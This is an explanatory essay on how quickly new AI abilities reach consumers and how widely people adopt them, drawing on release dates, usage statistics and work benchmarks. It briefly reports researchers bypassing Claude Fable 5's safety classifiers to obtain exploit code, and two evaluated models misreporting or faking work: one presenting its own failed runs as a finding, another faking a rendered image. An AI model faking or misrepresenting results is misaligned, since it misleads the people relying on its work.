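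GPT-4 became available in Bing about six months after its training ended, and in ChatGPT about seven months after. If we count from the model's announcement instead, there was no delay. ChatGPT offered it the same day, and Bing's users had already been using it for five weeks without knowing it.

The announcement is a poor starting point for measuring the delay because the company chooses the date. If it doesn't announce the model until the product is ready, the measured delay will be zero, however long its staff have had the model. The end of training would be better, but companies rarely publish that date, and work on the model continues afterwards. OpenAI spent six months on GPT-4's behaviour before the launch and had more than 50 outside experts look for ways to misuse it. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, the base model was only slightly better than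 GPT-3.5, and most of GPT-4's lead came from post-training. Much of the seven months between the end of training and the launch therefore went into changing the weights, and that time was not product overhang.

Bing's chatbot gave users access to GPT-4 five weeks before the model's own release. Fortune reported that the chatbot sometimes insisted on false information or tried to persuade users to leave their spouses. Microsoft's design choices may have contributed to this behavior, so it does not prove that GPT-4 needed the extra five weeks.

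The date when developers first get access to a model has become almost useless as a starting point for measuring the delay. Developers had GPT-3 long before the public had a chatbot, but many subscribers could use GPT-4 while developers were still on the waiting list. When OpenAI released GPT-4o's image generator in 2025, ChatGPT users had it weeks before developers did, so the delay measured from developer access would be negative. Outside companies have largely lost the head start they used to have in finding uses for a new model.

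### What the dates look like since 2023

A reasonable compromise is to measure the delay from the day a company first shows an ability in public to the day consumers can use it in a finished product. The table lists each ability separately because abilities of the same model can take different amounts of time to reach consumers.

| Model and ability | First shown | Consumer access | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
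| GPT-4, text | 14 March 2023 | Same day, in ChatGPT Plus | None |
| GPT-4o, text | 13 May 2024 | Same day, in ChatGPT | None |
| GPT-4o, natural speech | 13 May 2024 | September 2024, for most subscribers | 4 months |
| GPT-4o, making images | 13 May 2024 | 25 March 2025, in ChatGPT | 10 months |
| o1-preview, long reasoning | 12 September 2024 | Same day, for ChatGPT subscribers | None |
| Claude Mythos class | April 2026 | 9 June 2026, as Claude Fable 5 | 2 months |
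| Muse Spark 1.1 | July 2026 | Same day, in Meta's app | None |
| Gemini 4 Neon, in the Gemini app | 18 November 2026 | Same day, for subscribers | None |
| Gemini 4 Neon, in Google Search | 18 November 2026 | 3 December 2026, for subscribers | 15 days |

By this measure, the wait for a better text model to reach a chatbot had fallen to zero by March 2023, so it could not get any shorter after that. The long waits in the table involve either a new kind of output or an ability the company considered dangerous.

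"Consumer access" often means access for people who pay. OpenAI capped how much GPT-4 each subscriber could use and warned that it expected to be severely short of computing capacity. It made GPT-4o cheap enough to include in the free version of ChatGPT. A company may also add a model to some of its products later than others. *Google AI Mode Gets Gemini 4 Neon For Subscribers* (Schwartz, 2026) reported that Neon had "finally" arrived in AI Mode, the chatbot inside Google Search, about two weeks after the model's launch. The same paying customers could already use it in the Gemini app. *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* (Moon, 2026) reported that Google had added Argon, an earlier model, to both products on 13 October, when it extended access to more users.

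### Why replacing a model is quick

In 2020 OpenAI had no consumer product to put GPT-3 in. By 2026 OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta all had apps with large numbers of users, so each company could add a new model to its app as soon as the model was ready.

Apps also need little change to use a new model. A chatbot sends text to a model and displays the reply, whichever model it is. OpenAI let developers call GPT-4 through the same interface as GPT-3.5 Turbo, and said it would move them to newer versions automatically unless they chose to stay on an old one. Microsoft likewise said Bing would benefit as OpenAI updated its models.

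Competition gives companies a reason to hurry. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that held back a finished model for three months could lose its whole lead. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because the companies began offering their own apps at about the same time as they began facing close rivals.

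Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect AI to spread slowly, agree that companies can now deploy new abilities almost instantly. AI as Normal Technology contrasts this with home internet access in the 1990s, when people waited for computer prices to fall and had often practised at work or at a friend's house before buying one. A new AI feature arrives in an app that people already have, so they must decide at once whether to use it. But access to a model can still come before the features that help people use it. Reasoning models reached ChatGPT subscribers on the day OpenAI announced them, but the automatic switcher that helped people use them came 11 months later.

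### Ten months for a picture

GPT-4o's image generator is an exception because the interface already existed. Users could describe a picture to ChatGPT, which made it with DALL-E 3, a separate OpenAI model. GPT-4o did not replace DALL-E 3 when it launched in May 2024, so an existing interface was not enough for a quick release.

GPT-4o could already make images by then. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a picture it had made of a man writing on a chalkboard. Killian, in *OpenAI President Shares The First Image Created By GPT-4o*, was impressed by the long passage of legible text, which DALL-E 3 struggled to produce, but noticed an oddly shaped hand and inconsistent lighting. One picture chosen by the company's president is also weak evidence of how often the model got things right.

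GPT-4o could process and produce speech directly, but OpenAI released it with only text output at first. In *Hello GPT-4o* (2024), OpenAI said it would spend the "upcoming weeks and months" on infrastructure, on usability through post-training, and on safety, including for speech. ChatGPT's older voice mode had used three separate models to transcribe speech, answer, and read the answer aloud. This lost the speaker's tone and took an average of 5.4 seconds with GPT-4, compared with about a third of a second for GPT-4o. OpenAI promised subscribers an early version of the new voice mode within weeks, but most of them waited until September.

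The image generator came out in March 2025, ten months after OpenAI first showed it. OpenAI's *Introducing 4o Image Generation* (2025) credited the results partly to "aggressive post-training", and ETCentric's *OpenAI Delivers Native GPT-4o Image Generator to ChatGPT* (2025) cited a Wall Street Journal report that the improvement had taken a year of work. The released model was therefore better than the one OpenAI had shown. Some of the delay was still product overhang, since many people would have been happy with the 2024 version, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how much. Competition did not shorten the wait enough for OpenAI to be first, as Willison (2025) pointed out in *Introducing 4o Image Generation* that Google's Gemini had beaten it.

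### New kinds of product still take months

The delay for a new kind of product has not fallen comparably. It was probably three to ten months for ChatGPT and about four for Claude Code, and Manus came out the month after Claude Code. Cowork, much the same agent in an ordinary window, arrived almost eight months after Claude Code's general release.

These cases are few, and all of them succeeded. A product that is possible with today's models but that nobody has thought of would have a longer wait, and no list can include it yet. The cases still suggest that faster programming will not remove the delay, since ChatGPT's website and Cowork both took little time to build once their makers decided that people wanted them. All these waits are shorter than the 15 to 28 months that Apple II owners spent without a spreadsheet.

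### Holding back Mythos

Anthropic deliberately kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public, although it already had a chatbot and a coding agent that could have run the model. It unveiled Mythos in April 2026 but gave it only to selected companies, through a programme called Project Glasswing, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Clark said the company had expected its next big model to have such skills without any special elicitation, according to Washington Technology's *World needs to ‘get ready’ for more powerful AI, Anthropic co-founder says* (2026).

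A model of the same class reached the public about two months later. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, both released on 9 June, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to trusted Glasswing partners. Fable 5 was generally available the same day through Anthropic's API and cloud services from Amazon, Microsoft and others, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases and Temporarily Suspends Claude Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic's staff had access to it earlier, and Sumner used a pre-release version during the Bun rewrite in May.

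Fable 5 depends on classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for dangerous requests and answers. When they detect one, they block Fable 5 from responding, and an older model, Opus 4.8, handles the request instead. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the limit still can't reach the model's most dangerous abilities. In the month before the launch, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on these protections.

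The resulting product overhang is deliberate. The same model can write ordinary software and build attacks on it, but the public product blocks the attacks, along with some legitimate security work close to what is prohibited. There is no planned end to the delay for these blocked abilities.

### Taken away after three days

The public lost access to Fable 5 almost immediately. On 12 June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide to the order, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), called it an escalation in the use of export controls. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days later.

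The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code that exploited one. Anthropic replied that less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit. If that is right, the suspension did very little to protect the public, though Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also interrupts harmless coding and debugging more often, so the product customers got back does slightly less than before.

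Anthropic also promised to let the government test models that advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Most earlier releases did not have this stage. It might not add much time if the tests run alongside the company's own, but a bad result could stop a launch.

### The pause of November 2026

By late November Anthropic was holding back more than one ability. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. He added that this had pushed back some launches, in a passage quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had also restricted its own employees' use of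 one frontier model during further testing.

The same essay announced two other delays that are easy to confuse with this one. Anthropic moved the start of its next model's pretraining from November to January, which postpones the model but doesn't directly affect how long it waits for release once finished. Rojas (2026) noted in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that customers keep the current models. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones, but that rule does not cover sales to the public.

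Product overhang is measured from a model's release, so a model that no outsider can use doesn't count. The effect on the public is much the same, because they can't use an ability that already exists. Holding a model back also makes announcement dates even less useful for measuring the delay. If Anthropic finished a model, held it for months and then launched it in its app on the day it was announced, the measured delay would be zero.

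It is less certain that safety work takes longer than it used to. OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4 before releasing it, but Anthropic has not said when Mythos finished training, so there is no comparable figure for it. Some of the apparent increase may come from companies disclosing waits they used to keep private. The open-ended restriction on Mythos 5 and the 19-day suspension are harder to explain this way, since in both cases a working product existed that the public could not use.

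A voluntary restriction by Anthropic would delay the public's access to a model only until another company released an equivalent. Clark expected other companies to have systems like Mythos within a few months, and Chinese developers to release the weights of similar models a year to 18 months after that. Amodei's proposed law would apply to every frontier company. According to the TechCrunch report in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), it would let government agencies block the release of models whose safeguards had not kept up with their abilities.

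The delay has shrunk to almost nothing when a better model goes into an existing app, but it has grown for abilities that could do serious harm. For example, Google put Neon in its app on the first day, while TrustList's *Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) reports that a version specialised for security was going first to a group of trusted defenders.

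## Does ChatGPT's growth show that AI spreads fast?

A company can put a new model in its app in a day, but people may take much longer to start using a new ability regularly and for something that matters to them. People who think adoption is fast usually cite ChatGPT's growth. If the public took to AI as soon as it had a convenient product, the lack of one was probably the main obstacle. But if most people signed up and then used ChatGPT only a little, it largely replaced a product overhang with an adoption overhang.

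### How many people use ChatGPT?

Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* reports that ChatGPT gained its first million users in five days and made headlines in February 2023 for reaching 100 million within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. The 100 million figure came from SimilarWeb, a company that estimates traffic partly from browser extensions. OpenAI had not published it. Two people with knowledge of the real figures told The New York Times that after two months ChatGPT had more than 30 million users and roughly five million visits a day. Willison, in *How ChatGPT Kicked Off an A.I. Arms Race*, considered these figures much more reliable. At that rate, the average user visited about once every six days.

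OpenAI's own weekly counts start later. *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog* (Willison, 2025) noted Altman's figures of 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025. Digital Watch's *ChatGPT reaches 800 million weekly users as OpenAI's value hits $500 billion* and CTV News reported several of the other weekly counts.

| Date | Users | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million | OpenAI |
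| January 2023 | 100 million in the month | Outside estimate |
| January 2023 | More than 30 million | People who had seen the figures |
| November 2023 | 100 million a week | OpenAI |
| December 2024 | More than 300 million a week | OpenAI |
| March 2025 | 500 million a week | OpenAI |
| August 2025 | 700 million a week | OpenAI |
| October 2025 | More than 800 million a week | OpenAI |
| February 2026 | More than 900 million a week | OpenAI |
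| July 2026 | More than 1 billion "active users" | OpenAI |
| September 2026 | More than 1.2 billion a week | OpenAI |

The number of distinct people is probably somewhat lower. Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* (2026) cites a footnote in *How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 study by researchers from OpenAI and several universities. OpenAI counts logged-in users by account and logged-out users by browser cookie, so someone who has two accounts, or who uses ChatGPT logged out on both a phone and a laptop, counts twice. Adding logged-out visitors to the public figures would also have looked like growth, and it is unclear when OpenAI began including them. The apparent 20% rise between July and September 2026 is doubtful too, because July's figure was for "active users" of OpenAI's models, which may not mean weekly users of ChatGPT.

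ChatGPT would still have grown faster than Facebook did even if its user count were heavily inflated. The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years* reports that Facebook took eight and a half years to reach a billion. A billion is easier to reach now because far more people are online, but ChatGPT has also reached a larger share of them. Four and a half years after its launch, Facebook had about 100 million users, or roughly 7% of the people then online. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are about 20% of the roughly 6 billion people online in 2025.

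### The case that AI is spreading unusually fast

Epoch AI also compared AI's adoption with household data on technologies from electricity to the internet, and concluded that people are adopting AI faster than most technologies in history. Verasight's *Americans have embraced AI quicker than television and cell phones* (2026) reports that 64% of American adults surveyed around the start of 2026 had used AI tools in the past month.

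In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made the most forceful case that AI spreads fast. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group that expects AI to improve very rapidly. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that in areas like criminal justice and insurance, organisations still mostly use decades-old statistical methods to make predictions about people. Alexander thought they were looking at the most cautious users, when the most eager ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital that wants software to predict sepsis has to hold meetings, spend millions of dollars and train its staff, but a doctor can just open ChatGPT.

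Alexander concluded that AI appeared to be "the fastest-spreading technology ever". He cited a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. In a survey of programmers, 62% already used AI to help them code. He thought AI spread quickly because it is so general, and in some ways so like a person, that people can fit it into their work much as a lawyer consults a paralegal.

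Later figures support his point about institutions. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, reports that about 41% of American workers used generative AI for work in November 2025, while about 18% of firms had adopted AI at the end of the year. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because most firms are small and a survey of firms counts each one equally, whatever its size. But many employees probably began using AI before their employers had a formal plan for it.

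Alexander also suggested that the simplest measure of how much AI matters to people may be how much they will pay for it. ChatGPT does well on this measure. Faisal's *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced in December 2026 that it had more than 100 million paying subscribers, or about one in twelve of its weekly users. The figure it reported in February, more than 50 million, left out business plans, so the number may not have doubled. OpenAI also seems to be putting less weight on its user count. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants Workers Focused on Revenue Growth Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company wants employees to focus on short-term revenue instead of attracting more users.

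### Deployment is not diffusion

In September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor called the debate over the speed of diffusion "surreal" in AI as Normal Technology. They distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company deploys an ability by putting it in a product that people can open. Diffusion depends on how many people use the ability, for how long and for what. Google deployed Neon in a day, but that doesn't show how far Neon has spread.

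Narayanan and Kapoor called the popular chart of how quickly ChatGPT reached 100 million users perhaps the most misleading argument of all, because it compares different kinds of services. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter are of little use until a person's friends join, so they tend to start slowly. Spotify was invitation-only at first. Netflix began with a limited catalogue and required a subscription. ChatGPT was free and useful even to its first user. They added that Pokémon Go and Threads, a social app from Meta, grew as fast or faster at first, and that Threads then turned out to be something of a disappointment. In any case, the two months ChatGPT took to reach 100 million users is too short a time for people to change how they work.

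These criticisms of the chart are mostly right, and the weakness of the 100 million estimate strengthens them. The critics' account of what happened next is less convincing. They wrote that ChatGPT took another year to grow from 100 million to 200 million users, and took this as a sign that it had run out of curious early adopters. But if it had closer to 30 million users in January 2023, growth slowed much less than they supposed. It also didn't stay slow, because OpenAI's count of weekly users rose from 300 million to 700 million in the eight months before August 2025. ChatGPT has grown more slowly since then, but it is not the whole market. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* found that between August and November 2025, monthly users increased by about 5% for ChatGPT and about 30% for Google's Gemini.

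The argument over doctors is really about whether asking a chatbot to check a decision is a deep use of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor cited an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but this included uses such as transcribing dictated notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is far below Alexander's 76%, though the surveys presumably differed in their questions and in the doctors they covered. Yet both sides describe much the same sensible habit. Alexander and his colleagues type in a treatment plan and ask whether the AI sees any problems, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that even an unreliable AI is very helpful for finding errors. Alexander considers this a deeper use of AI than a program that calculates a patient's risk of sepsis, while Narayanan and Kapoor see it as a doctor doing the same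 job with one more check.

### How much of the working day does AI take up?

The best evidence on how much people use AI comes from an online survey of Americans aged 18 to 64 by the economists Bick, Blandin and Deming, published in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They modelled their questions on those the US government had asked about computers since 1984. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) reported that in the first wave, in August 2024, 39.4% of respondents used generative AI, but it assisted only between 0.5% and 3.5% of all work hours. Narayanan and Kapoor relied heavily on the contrast between these two figures.

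The range is wide because people reported their time in bands. A second wave that November added more data, and the combined estimate was between 1% and 5%. On the days when workers used AI, 21% used it for less than 15 minutes, 47% for 15 to 59 minutes, and 32% for an hour or more. If everyone was at the bottom of their band, the average was about 26 minutes (0.47 × 15 + 0.32 × 60), or 5.5% of an eight-hour day. About 9% of workers used AI every working day and 14% on some days. If we assume that the second group used it on half their days, then the share of all work hours was

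(0.09 + 0.14 / 2) × 5.5% ≈ 0.9%

which is close to the bottom of the published range.

The economists have since raised their estimates for 2024. The published version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* gives 45% of adults instead of about 40%. Their continuing series, which the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes in its FRED database, begins with 4.1% of work hours, which is above the top of the range that Narayanan and Kapoor quoted. These are the first and latest figures from FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* and The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

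| | Around the third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 44.6% | 61.8% |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours that it assisted | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours that it saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% | 2.2% |

The work hours assisted by AI rose by about half, mostly because more people were using it. If AI assisted 6.3% of all work hours and 39.2% of workers used it in a given week, it assisted about 16% of those workers' time, or 6.4 hours of a 40-hour week. The same calculation for 2024 gives 5.8 hours. So the average user relied on AI only slightly more than in 2024, even though the models had improved enormously.

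Measuring AI use by hours at work leaves out most of what people do with ChatGPT. According to *How People Use ChatGPT*, 700 million weekly users sent about 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 each. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% in June 2024 to 73% a year later. Helping someone cook dinner or understand a medical letter has some value, but it doesn't count towards work hours and adds little to economic statistics.

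Alexander objected more generally to measuring hours. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, he wrote, yet nobody would call Amazon unimportant. Agents strengthen this objection. When Sumner had 64 copies of Claude rewriting Bun, they did far more work than he could have done in the hours he spent supervising them. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, similarly argues that surveys of adults leave out companies' use of AI through APIs and probably miss the heaviest users. But such users are still a small minority. When OpenAI announced its 1.2 billion weekly users, it said more than 35 million of them, or about 3%, used ChatGPT Work and its programming agent, Codex, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026).

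Other surveys agree that many people use AI, though their totals differ. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots* gives the main result, that 49% used chatbots, up from 33% a year earlier. Pew's figure is lower than that of Bick and colleagues partly because it includes people over 64 and asks only about chatbots. Self-reports may also miss AI that people use without thinking of it as AI, such as autocomplete, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*

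### The personal computer at the same age

Bick and colleagues date personal computers from the IBM PC in August 1981 and generative AI from ChatGPT in November 2022, so each technology was about three years old when these surveys took place. The figures for AI come from FRED, Allen and FRED's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Outside of Work*.

| | Computers, October 1984 | Generative AI, late 2025 |
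|---|---|---|
| Adults who used it at all | 20% | 56% |
| Workers who used it for their job | 25% | 41% |
| Adults who used it outside work | 5% | 50% |

By share of adults, AI's lead is very large, and most of it comes from use outside work. Other reasonable starting dates don't reverse the result, though the choice of dates is debatable, and Bick and colleagues admit that they chose theirs partly from ChatGPT's answers. The Apple II and two other popular computers went on sale in 1977, seven years before the 1984 survey. If we count AI from the launch of Jasper in 2021, it took between four and five years to reach 56%. The 1984 survey also asked about any computer, so it counted people using mainframe terminals, and the share using a personal computer must have been lower.

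There is no comparable figure for hours from 1984, but we can work out how much time workers would have had to spend on computers to match AI. A quarter of workers used a computer. If they spent a quarter of their working time on it, or two hours a day, computers would have taken up 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of all work hours, almost exactly AI's share in mid-2026. Secretaries and other administrative workers were among the heaviest early users, and someone who typed letters on a word processor could easily spend four or five hours a day at it, while a manager might have checked a spreadsheet for ten minutes. The average was quite plausibly above two hours, which would put computers ahead of AI on this measure.

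Narayanan and Kapoor went further in their original essay, writing that AI's adoption may have been "much slower" than the PC's, depending on the measure. Computers would have had twice AI's share of hours only if users averaged four hours a day at them. This was possible in a typing pool but seems unlikely across all occupations.

AI's spread also looks less impressive once the price of a computer is considered. The cheapest IBM PC cost more than $1,500 in 1981, so a company that bought one presumably expected a lot from it, whereas anyone can try ChatGPT for free. As Bick and colleagues note, similar rates of use at work therefore don't imply similar benefits. *AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects the comparison with computers and instead compares AI to social media, search engines and smartphones, which took years rather than decades to take off. Search engines may be the best match, because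 they were also free and useful from the first day. But people could start using Google quickly because they already had computers and internet connections, as ChatGPT's users did.

Generative AI has therefore spread faster than the PC and the internet did, measured by how many people use it a few years after the first popular product. There is no good evidence that the working hours people spend using it have grown faster too, and its use in most jobs is still shallow. The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that in more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but that fewer than 3% of tasks are ones for which at least half of the people who do them use AI. A free chat window was enough to get hundreds of millions of people to try AI, but AI is not yet the normal way to do more than a few parts of their jobs.

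## How much ability goes unused today, and is the product to blame?

AI models improved greatly between 2024 and 2026, but the average worker who used them relied on them only slightly more. A growing share of what the models can do may be going unused, or the improvements may matter less in ordinary work than on tests. People at the companies that sell AI mostly give the first explanation.

### The sevenfold gap

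The best-known figure comes from OpenAI's January 2026 report on the capability overhang. To measure how deeply people use ChatGPT, OpenAI counted reasoning tokens, which a model writes before its answer. It included only subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan, so that everyone had access to the same models and tools. A heavy user, at the 95th percentile, used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median user, and almost three times as many per message. Heavy users therefore probably sent a little over twice as many messages (7 / 3 ≈ 2.3). OpenAI employees averaged 15 times the median subscriber's total.

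These ratios compare users with one another, so they can't show how much of the models' ability goes unused. If every subscriber used twice as much reasoning, the ratio would still be seven. OpenAI acknowledges that its measure doesn't capture the upper limit of what the tools can do, and argues that the true gap is larger because the comparison leaves out people on the more expensive Pro plan and abilities available only through the API. But most activities have a few enthusiasts who do far more than everyone else. The keenest library members probably borrow several times as many books as the typical member, who may still be reading as much as they want.

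Reasoning tokens also measure how much computation a user consumes rather than how much they benefit, and someone who wants a recipe doesn't need many. Heise's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* criticised OpenAI for equating heavy use of reasoning with productivity. OpenAI's main evidence for the link is a survey of 9,000 workers at almost 100 companies, in which people who used more of the advanced features reported saving more time. But people whose work suits AI would use more features and save more time anyway, so the survey doesn't show that a typical user would save as much by copying them.

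Differences between countries are hard to interpret for a similar reason. ChatGPT Plus subscribers in Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam used more reasoning on average than those in many richer countries. But as OpenAI notes, the $20 subscription is a larger share of income in poorer countries, so people who pay for it there may be unusually keen users.

Heise also pointed out that OpenAI would benefit most from heavier use. In its January statement, OpenAI equated seven times the thinking with seven times the computing power. OpenAI's *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* reports that the company's revenue and computing power grew together between 2023 and 2025, each rising about tenfold. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, repeated the sevenfold figure when she described most people's use of AI as shallow. OpenAI has less incentive to encourage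 heavier use among customers on a flat fee, since a Plus subscriber who starts using seven times as much reasoning costs the company more and pays the same. OpenAI's diagnosis may still be right, but its commercial interest is a good reason to look for evidence from elsewhere.

OpenAI has also proposed two different remedies. In its report to governments, it offers AI in schools, skills certificates and partnerships with ministries, which are remedies for an adoption overhang. In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, OpenAI's applications chief, Fidji Simo, promised better products, including a ChatGPT that remembers more context, connects to other services and acts without being asked.

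Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, agreed in June 2026 that models could do more than people used them for. But he put little of the blame on products alone, according to Microsoft's *Five ways we’re confusing AI capability and AI reality*. Companies have old systems to connect and change slowly, and some fields lack quick feedback. For example, a model can propose a particle physics experiment, but running it takes expensive equipment and a lot of expert labour. Scott also said that much of what he was building with coding agents had been impossible the previous November. If so, the unused ability in programming was quite new.

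Cherny's view is the closest to product overhang in the strict sense, but the historical comparison he gave Platformer involves more than missing products. He said it took about 70 years from the invention of the tractor until American farms had more tractors than horses. Tractors were expensive, farmers needed training, and the early machines were themselves limited, since they might work for wheat but not for corn.

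### When ChatGPT began choosing the model

Reasoning models provide a clearer case, because OpenAI changed how people reached an existing ability and then reported how use changed. In August 2025 GPT-5's automatic switcher, or router, began choosing between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, as OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* explains. Altman gave these figures for the share of users who used a reasoning model on a given day:

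| | Before GPT-5 | Just after its release |
|---|---|---|
| Free users | Under 1% | 7% |
| Plus subscribers | 7% | 24% |

Use rose at least sevenfold among free users and more than threefold among subscribers. Willison (2025) quoted the figures on 10 August, three days after GPT-5 came out, so they may include some people who were just trying out the new model.

Strictly speaking, this was an adoption overhang, because people could already select a reasoning model. Narayanan blamed slow habits when he spoke to O'Reilly. Those could explain an adoption overhang, but they don't fit the speed of this change, since habits rarely change in three days. An awkward product can therefore cause an adoption overhang, and a company can sometimes reduce one without teaching its customers anything.

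OpenAI soon partly reversed the change. On 11 December 2025, it stopped switching models automatically for free users and subscribers to the cheaper Go plan, and gave them the fast GPT-5.2 Instant by default, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* cites a person familiar with the matter who said the router had reduced the number of daily ChatGPT users. The router also raised costs by sending more questions to reasoning models, which are more expensive to run and can take minutes to answer.

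Many free users evidently preferred a quick answer to a better one for the questions they were asking, so not all their unused reasoning was wasted. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT*, in 2026 the company gave free users a Think button for harder questions and gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider that sets how much thought goes into an answer. These controls returned the choice to users in a simpler form. OpenAI does not seem to have said how many free users chose reasoning after it removed the router. That figure would show whether people had acquired a habit, with the share staying near 7%, or whether the router had caused nearly all of the increase, with the share falling back to 1%.

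### How well models do real work

The rival explanation is that products do little because the models still fall short on real work. Epoch AI's staff tested this in October 2026 by giving six models 11 tasks from their own jobs, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). They graded the results against a list of what they would expect from a colleague.

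*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of those expectations on average. Epoch AI would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. A better interface would not have prevented that mistake, because the model already had the relevant results and misread them.

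In the November results for newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Hong found the newer models still below the standard for employees. They tended to reuse existing ideas and rely on their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better work by people. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have about the same score on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks, so a 17-point difference on real work is surprisingly large. Estimates of unused ability based on benchmark scores could easily be wrong by that much or more.

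Epoch AI is a single employer and a research group, while the Remote Labor Index covers a much wider range of work. The index consists of 240 real freelance projects in 23 fields, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours in total, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. Scale AI, which developed the index with the non-profit Center for AI Safety, puts the median project at about 11.5 hours and $200. An agent does each project from start to finish, and human judges decide whether the result is at least as good as the professional's.

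The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, or 38 projects, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3% and GPT-5.5 reached 6.3%.

The researchers tried to keep poor products from limiting the models. They ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, and gave each one a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised the work, and the first revised it until the critic approved it or the budget ran out. Few customers have a setup this elaborate, but Fable 5 still failed on 84% of the projects. Its engagement ring design looked much better than earlier attempts, but on close inspection the prongs were too crude for professional work. GPT-5.5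 used an image generator to fake a picture of a redesigned bathroom because its 3D model was untextured and misshapen.

Cost would have ruled out some of these uses anyway. Fable 5 could spend up to $150 on a project. At that limit, each acceptable result would cost about $950 ($150 / 0.158), while the average project was worth roughly $600. Most runs probably cost less, but the client would also have to identify the bad results, about five in every six.

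Estimates of unused ability depend heavily on the test. In its January report, OpenAI cited GDPval, its own test of professional tasks from 44 occupations. GPT-5.2 did about 70% of those tasks to an expert's standard, but it succeeded on only 2.5% of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Freelance projects often require graphical software that agents still use badly, which probably explains part of the difference.

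Neither number measures how much of a job AI can do. Brand and Burnham (2026) reviewed both tests in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* and found the tasks well defined and relatively self-contained, so even high scores would not mean that AI could take over a whole profession. On the other hand, the Remote Labor Index gives no credit for unfinished work, even though a ring design that needs only its prongs corrected may still save a jeweller several hours.

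### Programmers who were slower with AI

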